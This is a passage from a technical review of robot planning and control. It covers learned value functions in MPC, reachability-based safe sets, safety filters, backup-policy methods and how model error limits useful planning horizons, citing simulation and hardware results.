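A value function can also guide the middle of a plan. In *Value Function-Guided MPPI for Hierarchical Planning and Control in Off-Road Autonomous Navigation*, Alavilli, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a driving policy in a simulator to follow waypoints, with penalties for damage and violent vertical movement. They trained a separate value network to predict how well the policy could drive to a single waypoint over the terrain ahead. The planner sampled 100 routes of up to 40 metres and scored each by adding up these values at waypoints 4 metres apart, together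 with the distance to the goal. Adding the values is reasonable because each covers only a short stretch of driving.

The vehicle reached its goal in 55 of 64 trials and got stuck 7 times, compared with 35 successes and 28 times stuck for a planner that used a hand-written penalty on steep pitch. The vehicle often took a longer route over smoother ground, and average vertical jerk fell by more than half. A better hand-written cost might have closed some of the gap. Updating the value network every two seconds during the drive made the ride slightly smoother but did not raise the success rate (the paper reports both 52 and 54 successes).

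*VIP-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Gupta and Kolathaya, 2026) used a learned value at the end of each plan for three simulated legged robots. Planning gave a higher average return than the learned policy alone in 14 of 18 combinations of robot and terrain. For the four-legged robot, the return rose from 16.2 to 18.8 in narrow passages that required tilting the body, but fell from 28.4 to 27.2 on slopes. Many of the differences were similar in size to the variation between training runs. The comparison removed the whole planner, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the learned value.

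### Trading horizon against training

Banker and colleagues tested this trade-off on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly laps round a ring while avoiding four obstacles. MPPI with a 20-step horizon and 1,000 samples could not reliably complete laps within the constraints, even with a perfect model. It could do so when given a learned terminal value, with the same number of samples and a learned model instead of the perfect one.

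Their method, soft MPCritic, avoids the mismatch that Lin and colleagues found, because the planner that controls the quadrotor also computes the training targets for its value function. This would normally be slow, so each target calculation starts from a stored plan and needs a tenth as many samples as planning during flight.

Shortening the horizon while keeping 1,000 samples made the controller learn more slowly. The 20-step planner performed well within 200,000 time steps of experience, while the five-step planner took two million to reach high performance. In these experiments, a learned value could therefore replace much of the horizon, but the controller needed more training. Keeping the 20-step horizon and reducing the number of samples also made the controller worse, as did training with a single learned model instead of a group of four.

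### Copying a controller with a longer horizon

A designer can also train a short-horizon controller to behave like a long-horizon one, instead of estimating the cost beyond the horizon. *ZipMPC* (Rickenbach, Lahoud and Schaffernicht, 2025) does this for racing cars. A neural network takes the upcoming bends as input and adjusts the short-horizon controller's cost function so that its plans match those of the slower, long-horizon controller. The resulting controller achieved lap times close to the long-horizon controller's with about as much computation as a short horizon requires, and it completed some laps that the ordinary short-horizon controller could not.

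Copying becomes difficult when there are two good choices. Suppose a car can overtake on the left or the right, using an adjustment of −0.6 or +0.6 respectively. If the training examples contain both equally often, a network trained to minimise squared error learns to output their average, 0, and the car drives into the vehicle ahead.

Zhang (2026), in *ZipDrift*, measured this in a simulation with one slower car on a straight track. The short planner looked 0.15 seconds ahead and the long one 0.9 seconds. It was safe to pass on either side in 53 per cent of the situations. In the test situations where either side was safe, a network trained on the average of the good adjustments crashed 43 per cent of the time.

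The result depended heavily on the examples. An idealised version of ZipMPC crashed in 0.5 per cent of all test situations when the long-horizon planner always chose the better side, and in 16.5 per cent when that planner broke near-ties at random. A value function avoids this problem because it can give both sides a low cost and leave the choice to the short-horizon planner.

Zhang's own method generates several adjustments and uses a learned cost estimate, called a critic, to choose between them. In a harder version of the task with eight numbers to adjust, it crashed in 0.74 per cent of episodes, compared with 3.4 per cent for the idealised ZipMPC. With an older kind of generator, the crash rate was about the same, at 0.76 per cent. The controller chose its adjustment once and kept it for 2.4 seconds. Zhang did not test choosing again at every step, which might make the controller switch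 sides halfway through overtaking.

### Does a good value function make the horizon unimportant?

A planner that uses the exact value function gives the optimal controller at any horizon (see the first section). If the value function is learned, the planner searches for final states with a low estimated cost, including some whose estimates are low only because they are wrong.

For example, suppose a planner correctly estimates the cost of a safe final state as 10. It also considers unfamiliar states that each have a true cost of 20, but its estimates of them have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4. Each unfamiliar state then has about a 0.6 per cent chance of appearing to cost less than 10. The chance that the planner wrongly prefers at least one of them to the safe state rises as the search becomes more thorough, from 6 per cent with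 10 unfamiliar states to 46 per cent with 100 and nearly 100 per cent with 1,000.

In Zhang's experiments, too, the car crashed more often when the critic had more candidate adjustments to choose from. With random adjustments, the crash rate rose from 2.1 per cent of episodes with eight candidates to 3.8 per cent with 4,096. With Zhang's own generator, it rose from 0.46 per cent with eight candidates to 1.12 per cent with 64.

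A longer horizon may help by replacing some of the value function's estimate with predicted costs, but it also lets the planner reach more distant states, where the value function may have been trained on less data. The truck results are consistent with this but do not establish the cause. The best horizon length therefore depends on where the value function is accurate.

Even an accurate value function does not guarantee safety, because it measures expected cost. Suppose one route costs 100 and never leads to a crash, while another costs 80 but has a 1 per cent chance of a crash, to which the designer has assigned an additional cost of 1,000. The second route has an expected cost of 90, so the planner chooses it. A high enough crash cost would change this decision, but any finite crash cost still makes some risk of a crash acceptable.

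Discounting weakens the penalty further. In the truck study, a crash 20 seconds ahead carried only 13 per cent of its full penalty. Hamze and colleagues tried a discount factor closer to one, but the learned policy then avoided collisions by slowing almost to a standstill. They recorded no collisions in 100 episodes, but this is limited evidence of safety, because a controller that crashes in 3 per cent of episodes would have about a 5 per cent chance of the same result.

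A terminal set could supply the missing guarantee. The feasibility proof in the last section depends only on this set, so it still holds if the learned terminal cost is wrong. Hamze and colleagues had no such set because other vehicles can move into the truck's path at any time after the plan ends, which makes it hard to find states certain to remain safe.

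## Safe sets, safety filters and backup plans

A formula for the stopping distance was enough to define a safe terminal set for the car facing a wall. Most robots have no such formula, but the designer can compute the safe states numerically, train a network to recognise them, or have the controller check as it runs that a safe manoeuvre is still available.

### The best achievable margin

Let $h(x)$ measure how far a state is from breaking a constraint, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, with negative values for a violation. The safety value of a state is the smallest margin the system will ever have if the controller does all it can to keep that margin large:

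$$V_s(x) = \max_{u_0, u_1, \dots}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ h(x(t)), \qquad x(0) = x.$$

A cost-to-go adds up the costs of every step, while the safety value depends only on the worst moment. For the car, $h$ is the distance to the wall and the best response is full braking, so a car at distance $d$ and speed $v$, braking at deceleration $a$, has $V_s = d - v^2/2a$. At 20 m/s the value is 20 metres if the wall is 60 metres away, and −5 metres if it is 35 metres away.

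Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is the theory of computing this function. *CrossSafe* (2026) gives the discrete-time equation:

$$V_s(x) = \min\big\{ h(x),\ \max_{u \in U} V_s(f(x,u)) \big\}.$$

The worst margin is the smaller of the current margin and the worst future margin. Starting from $h$ and applying the right-hand side $N$ times gives the best achievable worst-case margin over $N$ steps. This margin is non-negative exactly on the $N$-step feasible set $F_N$.

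Let $S$ be the set of states with $V_s(x) \ge 0$. It is the largest control-invariant set that satisfies the constraints, for two reasons:

1. By the equation above, the best input leads to a state whose safety value is at least $V_s(x)$. A system in $S$ can therefore stay in $S$, where $h$ is never negative.
2. From any state in another control-invariant set, some inputs satisfy the constraints forever. The margin along that path never falls below zero, so the state also belongs to $S$.

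$S$ is therefore the set of viable states. Using $S$ as the terminal set rules out only plans that end in states where failure is certain, whereas the small terminal regions in Chen and Allgöwer's method also rule out many plans that end in safe states.

### From tables to networks

As with the ordinary value function, a grid can store $V_s$ only for systems with few state variables. At 50 points per variable and four bytes per entry, seven variables need about 3 terabytes. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) puts the practical limit at just under six dimensions.

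Beyond that, researchers usually train a neural network. One common method, DeepReach, writes the value with time $\tau$ remaining as

$$V_\theta(x,\tau) = h(x) + \tau\, n_\theta(x,\tau),$$

where $n_\theta$ is the network. With no time left, this equals the present margin, as it should. Training samples random states and reduces the error with which $V_\theta$ satisfies a continuous-time version of the equation above, starting with short times and gradually extending them.

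The method needs no grid, but it can still need a lot of data. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) reports that the edge of the safe set becomes harder to learn as the system grows more complex. Errors matter most at this edge, because they can label an unsafe state as safe. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, 2026) avoids one source of error by learning from the discrete-time equation, which doesn't need accurate gradients of the value function. Feng's filter worked on a physical radio-controlled car and on tracks that were not used in training.

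### What the guarantee requires

Wang and colleagues add the terminal constraint $V_s(x_N) \ge 0$ to ordinary MPC. They use the shifted-plan argument to prove that a controller starting in $S$ stays safe for any horizon length. The proof requires every condition in the table.

| Condition | What can happen if it fails |
|---|---|
| The safety value is exact | A plan ends in a state that only appears viable, and a later problem has no solution |
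| The model is exact | The system reaches a different state from the predicted one, possibly outside $S$ |
| The solver meets every constraint | The controller leaves $S$ although a safe plan exists |
| The constraints are known and do not change | A new obstacle makes some states in $S$ unsafe |

If the solver fails but nothing else does, the controller can keep its guarantee by following the rest of its last legal plan and then applying the input that maximises $V_s$.

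An inexact model needs a different definition of safety. The designer can assume the worst disturbance $d$ within known limits, replacing $V_s(f(x,u))$ in the equation with its minimum over $d$. The resulting set is smaller, but the system can stay in it under any disturbance within those limits.

### Errors on the unsafe side

DeepReach's training penalises overestimates and underestimates of the value equally. In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) compared DeepReach's learned values with exact ones in a simulated encounter in which one aircraft tries to avoid another. The learned value was too high at 34 per cent of states in the version with three state variables, and at 53 per cent in the version that described the same encounter with six.

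Their remedy trains the network to satisfy a slightly stricter equation. The exact solution of that equation never exceeds the true value and falls below it by at most $\epsilon\tau$, where $\epsilon$ is a chosen margin. The trained network only approximates this solution, but its value was too high at 4 per cent of states in the three-variable version and 1 per cent in the six-variable one.

Each network then served as a safety filter, which let a simple controller act until the learned value reached zero and then took over. The table gives collision rates.

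| System | State variables | No filter | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft | 3 | 21.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| The same encounter | 6 | 16.0% | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Three vehicles | 9 | 15.5% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% |

In the aircraft tests, every starting state was safe according to the exact solution, so the collisions were avoidable in principle. The other two tests had no exact solution, and failure may have been unavoidable from some of their starting states. All the networks covered one unit of time, so even a perfect one would have certified safety only for that period.

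The margin also gave some protection against errors in the model. When Givens and colleagues made the pursuing aircraft faster and the other slower than the filter assumed, the collision rate stayed about the same until the relative error in speed reached roughly $\epsilon$.

A simpler remedy is to make the ordinary DeepReach filter take over earlier, at a learned value above zero. This also eliminated collisions in a three-variable test, but the filter then intervened at least 60 per cent more often than ConDR. Too much caution can also increase collisions. One trial version of ConDR labelled every state unsafe and had a collision rate of 35 per cent, compared with 18 per cent without a filter. With every state rated unsafe, the filter was always in control and probably had little indication of which way to turn.

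A designer can also check a trained network. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) describes tests based on mixed-integer optimisation, which can prove that a learned set satisfies the constraints and that the system can stay in it. Proof time can grow exponentially with network size.

### Filters that look one step ahead

Many safety filters use a control barrier function. This is a function $b(x)$ that is non-negative only at allowed states, and for which every state with $b(x) \ge 0$ has a permitted input satisfying

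$$b(f(x,u)) \ge (1-\gamma)\, b(x), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the largest fraction of the margin that the system may use up in one step. The filter applies the input that satisfies this condition and is closest to the one the main controller proposes. The continuous-time version of the condition limits how fast $b$ may fall. For many robots this version is linear in the input, so the filter only has to solve a small, easy optimisation problem.

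Choosing a valid $b$ is the hard part. Suppose the car travels at 20 m/s, the filter acts every 0.1 seconds and $\gamma = 0.1$. If $b$ is the distance to the wall, the filter lets the car cover at most a tenth of the remaining distance per step. The car covers 2 metres per step, so the filter does not intervene until the wall is 20 metres away. The car needs 40 metres to stop, so distance is not a valid barrier function here.

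The safety value $d - v^2/2a$ is valid because full braking keeps it constant. With it, the filter starts to slow the car 60 metres from the wall, whereas with $\gamma = 1$ it would not brake until 42 metres and would then brake fully.

Even with a valid barrier, a filter that optimises only the present input can be short-sighted. Suppose a robot is directly west of the centre of a round pillar, its goal is directly east of the centre, and its main controller always drives straight towards the goal. The filter changes the controller's input as little as possible, and it only has to limit the robot's eastward speed. Adding sideways movement would change the input more without relaxing that limit, so the filter never does it. The robot slows down and stops safely at the pillar, but never reaches the goal.

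In less symmetrical cases the robot may get around the obstacle, but it turns late and abruptly. Such aggressive avoidance is a known weakness of one-step filters, according to do Nascimento and colleagues. They also note that the barrier condition can conflict with a second condition meant to bring the system to its target. A planner can resolve both problems by accounting for the whole detour.

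### A robot arm with a learned safe set

Using the safe set as a terminal constraint lets the planner use the whole horizon to reach it. In *Safe and Performant Deployment of Autonomous Systems via Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Jordana and colleagues (2025) first tested this on a simulated car with four state variables, using a safety value computed on a grid of 3.75 million points. Plain MPC was safe in 80, 90 and 98 per cent of runs with horizons of 10, 20 and 40 steps. With the terminal constraint, the figures were 100, 100 and 99 per cent, so a nearly exact safe set removed almost all the effect of horizon length on safety.

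The 2026 study by Wang and colleagues used a much harder system, a simulated seven-joint arm with 14 state variables. The arm had weakened motors and had to carry a heavy object past a cylindrical obstacle. Each time step lasted 0.04 seconds, so the horizons covered 0.24 to 0.6 seconds of a 15-second task.

Three controllers were compared from 100 random starting states at each horizon. The first, plain MPC, avoided the obstacle only within its planning window. The second passed plain MPC's output through a safety filter based on a learned safety value, and the third used the same learned value as a terminal constraint.

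| Horizon | Plain MPC: safe runs | With filter: safe runs | With terminal constraint: safe runs | Average planning time (in the same order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 steps | 53% | 80% | 80% | 10, 18, 34 ms |
| 8 steps | 70% | 83% | 81% | 13, 21, 29 ms |
| 10 steps | 81% | 88% | 84% | 16, 25, 30 ms |
| 12 steps | 83% | 90% | 84% | 19, 29, 31 ms |
| 15 steps | 84% | 82% | 88% | 23, 32, 35 ms |

With a six-step horizon, the learned safe set clearly helped. With 15 steps, the terminal constraint's advantage over plain MPC was four percentage points, which could easily be chance with 100 runs. Most differences between the filter and the terminal constraint could just as easily be chance. On average over each controller's own safe runs, the terminal constraint kept the arm further from the obstacle than the filter did at every horizon, and closer to the goal at every horizon except 15 steps.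 Plain MPC kept the arm closest to the goal at every horizon.

On this task, lengthening the horizon also improved safety with less computation time than adding the terminal constraint. Plain MPC with 15 steps was safe in 84 per cent of runs and took 23 milliseconds per plan, while MPC with the terminal constraint and six steps was safe in 80 per cent and took 34 milliseconds. The constrained solver needed about half as many iterations at 15 steps, but each iteration had to evaluate the neural network and its derivatives.

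The terminal constraint failed in 83 of its 500 runs, although in theory it should never fail. In 72 of those failures, the solver returned a plan that violated the constraint before the arm hit the obstacle, even though the learned value had rated the arm's state as safe until then. Wang and colleagues conclude that the constraint is hard to optimise, but the learned set may also have contained states from which no plan could satisfy it. The count does not distinguish between these cases. Falling back to the last plan that satisfied the constraint might have prevented some of the failures, but they describe no such fallback.

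A safety value can be hard to optimise because it may change very steeply at the edge of the safe set. For the earlier system $x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t)$, with inputs between −1 and 1, $x$ required to stay between −2 and 2, and a margin of $2 - |x|$, the safety value over ten steps is 1 at $x = 1$ and about −9 at $x = 1.01$. A solver that relies on slopes therefore has little indication of the edge from just inside the safe set, but gets an enormous correction just outside it. Requiring $V_s$ to exceed a small buffer allows for errors in the network, but Wang and colleagues found that a larger buffer could make the solver unstable.

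Each controller also ran ten times on a real arm, with a 12-step horizon and an obstacle that existed only in the software. The controller with the terminal constraint was safe in eight trials, the one with the safety filter in four and plain MPC in three. If the controllers were equally safe, a gap at least as large as eight to three would occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time, and one at least as large as eight to four about 17 per cent of the time. The results favour the terminal constraint, but ten trials per controller are too few to measure its advantage.

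### Keeping a backup plan

A controller can avoid computing a safe set for every state by checking a single manoeuvre from the state it is about to enter. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, review several methods of this kind. One of them, model predictive shielding, works as follows:

1. Simulate the main controller for one time step.
2. From the state it reaches, simulate a fixed backup policy, such as braking to a stop.
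3. Check that the whole path satisfies the constraints and ends in a known control-invariant set.
4. If it does, let the main controller act. If not, apply the backup policy now.

Suppose the car replans every 0.1 seconds and its backup plan is full braking. At 42 metres from the wall and 20 m/s, it can coast for one more step and still stop in time. At 41 metres it cannot, so the filter brakes at once, and the check passed at the previous step ensures that braking still works. If the first check succeeds and the model is exact, the system stays safe whatever the main controller proposes.

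The drawback is that the filter allows the main controller's actions only if the backup would work afterwards. Kim and colleagues simulated a robot in a narrow corridor, where an obstacle as wide as the corridor swept through repeatedly. The robot's backup was to hide in a side pocket. With model predictive shielding, it kept going back to the pocket and never reached its goal.

A related method called gatekeeper tests many possible times for switching to the backup and accepts the main controller if any of them works. With gatekeeper, the robot waited for the obstacle to pass once and then continued to the goal. The main controller ran 87.5 per cent of the time, compared with 55.3 per cent under model predictive shielding. This gain depends on how far ahead gatekeeper searches, which was ten seconds in the corridor.

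### Several backups and a limited view

No single backup suits every situation, so *Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) uses a library of simple policies, such as stopping, swerving in various directions and driving into a nearby room. At each step, the filter simulates all of them in parallel over a fixed period and finds the smallest margin along each path. It discards the policies that break a constraint and turns each remaining margin into a barrier condition. It then selects the condition that permits the largest range of inputs. From that range it applies the input closest to the main controller's proposal, so the robot need not follow the policy behind the selected condition.

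In one simulation, a hospital robot met stretchers that filled the corridor and moved at 3 m/s, slightly faster than the robot could drive. Stopping and retreating both led to a collision, so the robot had to wait in a side room. Other tests included a car that detected black ice only when it reached it, and quadrotors flying among moving obstacles. The table shows the share of 100 trials completed without failure. To succeed in the hospital test, the robot also had to reach its goal in time.

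| Test | Library filter | Same library, smallest immediate change | Best filter with one backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital corridor | 86% | 1% | 14% |
| Car on black ice | 100% | 66% | 86% |
| Quadrotor in a warehouse (simplified dynamics) | 100% | 18% | 32% |
| Quadrotor among 48 obstacles (full dynamics) | 100% | 84% | 99% |

The second column of results comes from a filter that had the same policies but chose whichever condition required the smallest change to the proposed input. It performed poorly, which shows that a large library is not enough. Kim and colleagues suggest that this rule lets the robot continue until it has too little room to escape. In the last test, though, the library filter had almost no advantage over a filter with one backup. In the hospital, the single backup was to retreat the way the robot had come, which could not work against faster stretchers, so the comparison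 there partly reflects a poor choice of backup.

A library can also lack a safe path when one exists. Kim and colleagues prove that a library contains a safe policy if one of its paths stays close enough to some safe path. If the margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle, and a safe path clears every obstacle by half a metre, a library path that always stays within half a metre of it is close enough. In the warehouse, increasing the number of directions from 4 to 64 reduced failures from 8 per cent to zero but raised computing time from 13 to 23 milliseconds per step.

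All these checks use only what the robot currently perceives, so a path that seems clear now may be blocked around a corner. For general policies, Kim and colleagues therefore certify only that the simulated path satisfies the known constraints for a few seconds. They do not certify that a solution will exist at the next step. Their proof of lasting safety requires that the dynamics and constraints are fixed, and that each backup policy ends in a known invariant set and gives a valid barrier function.

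For stationary obstacles, a robot can recover a lasting safety guarantee by treating everything it cannot see as blocked. If the car can see only 30 metres ahead, it must stay below 17.3 m/s so that it can always stop within that distance. If it assumes that the unseen road is clear and drives at 20 m/s, it will still be moving at 10 m/s when it hits a stationary lorry that appears 30 metres ahead. For moving obstacles, the guarantee also requires assumptions about how fast they can approach.

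Kim and colleagues also ran the filter on real machines. A small rover drove between waypoints for three minutes among three walking people. A quadrotor reached all 11 of its waypoints in each of two flights among virtual obstacles, and its onboard computer took about 32 milliseconds per step. Motion-capture cameras supplied the positions in both experiments, so they did not test how well the filter works with poor perception.

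### Barrier constraints with short and long horizons

A planner can also impose a barrier condition at every step of its window, instead of only requiring each predicted state to be clear of the obstacle. The condition limits how quickly the robot may approach the obstacle, so it can affect the plan before the obstacle comes within the window.

*Model Predictive Control for Safety-Critical Systems using Taylor's Theorem with Lagrange Remainder* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared four constraints for a simulated wheeled robot that had to pass a round obstacle. The first directly required predicted positions to lie outside the obstacle. Two were barrier conditions, one derived in discrete time and the other in continuous time. The fourth, the paper's own MPC-TLR method, uses a Taylor expansion to estimate the margin one step ahead.

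With a 24-step horizon and suitable settings, all four gave similar paths. With four steps, all the paths passed close to the obstacle, and those from the direct constraint and the discrete-time barrier cut slightly into it. Liu and colleagues also made the penalty on distance from the target 100 times heavier in the four-step test, so the shorter horizon was not the only difference.

They attribute the result partly to how many inputs each constraint can influence. In the planner's model, a change in acceleration alters the speed one step later and the position two steps later, so the last input in the plan doesn't affect any predicted position. The direct constraint and the discrete-time barrier involve three of the four inputs in a four-step plan, but 23 of 24 in the longer one. The other two constraints involve every input.

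The table shows how often the solver found a plan from 100 safe starting states, and how long it took on average. The barrier results are for one of the two settings tested.

| Constraint | Plan found, 4 steps | Plan found, 24 steps | Time, 4 steps | Time, 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 92% | 100% | 2.9 s | 1.3 s |
| Discrete-time barrier | 93% | 97% | 3.7 s | 1.3 s |
| Continuous-time barrier | 93% | 100% | 13.1 s | 7.9 s |
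| MPC-TLR | 96% | 100% | 13.0 s | 10.4 s |

The differences at four steps are too small to rank the methods. All the solving times are far longer than the robot's 0.1-second time step, so none of these implementations could run in real time. The shorter horizon took longer to solve, probably because a way round the obstacle was harder to find in so few steps.

None of the four constraints guaranteed safety. Liu and colleagues point out that studies often add a barrier condition to MPC without proving that the barrier is valid, and that a designer who has a valid one does not need MPC for safety, only for better performance. The planner also used an approximate model and checked the constraints only every 0.1 seconds. In the tests with longer horizons, every method except the continuous-time barrier sometimes let the robot cross the obstacle's edge between checks.

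## When a longer horizon makes the plan worse

A longer horizon reduces truncation error, but with a learned model it also makes the planner depend on less certain predictions. Beyond some length, the extra prediction error can outweigh the benefit of looking further ahead, even with unlimited computing power.

### How prediction errors grow

Suppose the model's prediction is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ after one step, for any state and input. Suppose also that, under the real dynamics, two states a distance $d$ apart are at most $Ld$ apart one step later if they receive the same input. Let $e_k$ be the distance between the predicted and real states after $k$ steps of the same plan.

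The next prediction starts from a state that is already wrong by $e_k$. The dynamics stretch this to at most $Le_k$, and the model adds up to $\varepsilon$ of its own. With $e_0 = 0$,

$$e_{k+1} \le L e_k + \varepsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e_N \le \varepsilon\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{N-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^N - 1}{L - 1}.$$

For $L = 1$ the sum is simply $N\varepsilon$. The table gives the bound for $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

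| Stretching per step | 5 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| $L = 0.8$ | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| $L = 1$ | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| $L = 1.2$ | 0.07 | 1.9 |

If $L$ is below 1, the effect of old errors fades and the bound never exceeds $\varepsilon/(1-L)$. With $L = 1.2$, a horizon four times as long makes the bound 25 times as large. For the earlier system $x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t)$, where $L = 2$, the bound at 20 steps is above 10,000.

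Real errors may grow more slowly, because they do not always add up in the same direction. *HaM-World* (2026) presents a learned world model and measures its errors on simulated control tasks. On a task where a robot finger had to spin an object, the model's squared error rose from 0.72 at three steps to 11.55 at twenty. The square root of that error grew fourfold while the number of steps grew almost sevenfold, so it grew much more slowly than it would at $L = 1.2$. The squared error of TD-MPC2 on the same task started higher, at 3.48, but reached only 3.90.

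The derivation assumes that the model makes each prediction from the previous one. Gao and Xu's model instead predicts every future state directly from the current one, and its errors grew considerably more slowly with the horizon than LeWM's.

Another remedy is to make many short predictions from states the agent has visited. Janner and colleagues popularised this in 2019 with model-based policy optimisation, which trains a policy on simulated runs that are sometimes only one step long. With $L = 1.2$, each of four five-step runs ends with an error of at most 0.07, while a single 20-step run may end with an error of 1.9. A learned value function has to account for everything after each short run.

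The planning horizon can also vary by state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) estimates how much error the model will accumulate around each state and sets the horizon accordingly. It learns to estimate this accumulated error by temporal-difference learning, much as other methods learn a cost-to-go.

### Where the two losses balance

For example, suppose truncation loss starts at 1 and falls by 30 per cent with each extra step. Suppose also that prediction error causes a loss equal to its size, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $L = 1.2$.

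| Horizon | Truncation loss | Loss from prediction error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.700 | 0.010 | 0.710 |
| 5 steps | 0.168 | 0.074 | 0.242 |
| 7 steps | 0.082 | 0.129 | 0.212 |
| 10 steps | 0.028 | 0.260 | 0.288 |
| 20 steps | 0.001 | 1.867 | 1.868 |

The best horizon is seven steps. A model ten times as accurate moves it only to eleven, because the error grows exponentially.

*Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) distinguishes two horizons. The effective horizon is the length beyond which additional exact information about the future adds no profit. In the earlier battery example it is three hours, because the owner cannot do better than selling at 90. The optimal horizon under uncertainty is the length that works best with imperfect forecasts. With exact information, planning past the effective horizon only wastes computing time.

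### Plans that the model overrates

The optimiser tends to choose plans whose costs the model underestimates, so the model's average error understates the error in the chosen plan. The same problem arises with a learned value function.

Suppose 1,000 plans have the same true cost and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. The planner chooses the plan with the lowest estimate, which will on average be 3.2 standard deviations too low. The chosen plan will therefore cost about 0.2 more than predicted if the standard deviation is 0.07, and about 6 more if it is 1.9. This does no harm when all the plans are equally good, but when they differ, errors with a standard deviation of 1.9 can easily make the planner choose an underestimated plan over a much better one.

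Younger notes that the problem is worse if the model learns only from recorded data, because no new experience corrects its predictions for actions missing from that data.

A planner can still choose well with inaccurate predictions if it ranks the plans correctly. If every predicted cost is within $\varepsilon$ of the true cost, the chosen plan's true cost is at most $2\varepsilon$ above that of the best plan. *HaM-World* tests the ranking by giving two models the same 64 candidate plans in each of 600 situations. Its own model ranked the best plan first in 33 per cent of the situations, and TD-MPC2 did so in 15 per cent.

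*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty et al., 2026) proves that some wrong rankings are almost unavoidable. It calls a model exploitable if the model rates one policy above another when the reverse is true. The main theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions, and any set of policies that includes all sufficiently small variations of some policy in it. On such a set, a model that ranks any pair of policies incorrectly is exploitable, except where either the model or reality rates all the policies equal.

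The proof compares how a small change in the policy affects expected reward in the model and in reality. If some small change raises the reward in the model but lowers it in reality, the model ranks the policies before and after the change in the wrong order. If the set contains no such change, the model's ranking must be identical to the real one. The theorem applies even to a set that contains only nearly optimal policies, so discarding bad policies does not remove the problem.

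However, the theorem does not say how large the mistakes are, and many may be negligible. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore also calculate a "safe horizon". Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and reality give to any set of next states. The model and reality cannot disagree about a pair of policies by more than $\eta$ each if

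$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \le \frac{(1+\eta) + \sqrt{(1-\eta)^2 + 4\eta/\delta}}{2},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon. For $\eta = 1$, the limit is 11 steps when $\delta = 0.01$ and 101 steps when $\delta = 0.0001$. Making the model a hundred times as accurate therefore lengthens the safe horizon only about ninefold. A simpler, slightly stricter rule is that the effective horizon should be below $\sqrt{\eta/\delta}$.

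"Safe" here means only that the model makes no large ranking mistakes, so a policy within the safe horizon may still break a constraint. The result also uses the same discount factor for planning and for judging the outcome. It shows that a faulty model is more dangerous when the distant future matters, but it doesn't show that a planner should ignore the distant future in those cases.

A planner that could detect its unreliable predictions would have less need for a short horizon. Gao and Xu give their planner a rough check of this kind. The planner predicts the end of each plan both directly and through an intermediate state, and penalises the plan if the two predictions differ. This raised average success from 90.5 to 92.0 per cent.

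### Planning with little data

In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015), Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues explain when a planner should discount the future more heavily than the task does. They judge policies by the task's discount factor, $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, but let the planner use a smaller one, $\gamma$. The planner's effective horizon is 10 steps when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 steps when $\gamma = 0.99$.

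For fixed rewards, the discount factor $\gamma$ determines which policies could be optimal under some possible dynamics. At $\gamma = 0$ there is only one, which takes the highest immediate reward in every state (assuming no ties). As $\gamma$ rises, the set gains policies and loses none. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, it eventually contains at least $|A|^{|S|-2}$ policies if some states offer better rewards than others. For 10 states and two actions, this is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

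When the planner has many policies to choose from and little data, it may choose one that fits chance patterns in the data. This is overfitting, as when a very flexible curve passes through every point in a small sample but predicts new points badly. A smaller $\gamma$ leaves fewer policies to choose from.

Suppose the model comes from $n$ observations of every action in every state, and rewards lie between 0 and $R$. With probability at least $1-p$, the planner's loss is at most

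$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}} - \gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}\,R \;+\; \frac{2R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{p}},$$

where $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that could be optimal. The first term is truncation error, which falls to zero as $\gamma$ approaches $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The second comes from overfitting, so it grows with $\gamma$ and shrinks with more data.

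Replacing $|\Pi_\gamma|$ with the number of all policies makes the square root, $s$, independent of $\gamma$. The bound is then lowest at an effective horizon of $1/(4s)$, provided this is between one step and the task's own horizon. This best horizon grows with $\sqrt{n}$, so doubling it takes four times as much data.

The bound is far too pessimistic for setting a horizon in practice. With 10 states, two actions and $p = 0.05$, it gives an effective horizon of 10 steps only after about 11,000 observations of each action in each state. Jiang and colleagues simulated 1,000 random problems of this size, with $\gamma_{\text{eval}} = 0.99$ and only 2 to 20 observations. An intermediate discount factor worked best on average, and the best value rose with the amount of data. As $\gamma$ increased, the chosen policy kept improving in the estimated model, but in the real problem it improved at first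 and then got worse.

*Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) credits Petrik and Scherrer with suggesting in 2009 that a lower discount factor may help when a planner's approximations are poor. The paper extends this idea to methods that learn from data without building a model, and its tests include one on simulated robots with limited data. It also reports that a low discount factor has had adverse effects in other settings.

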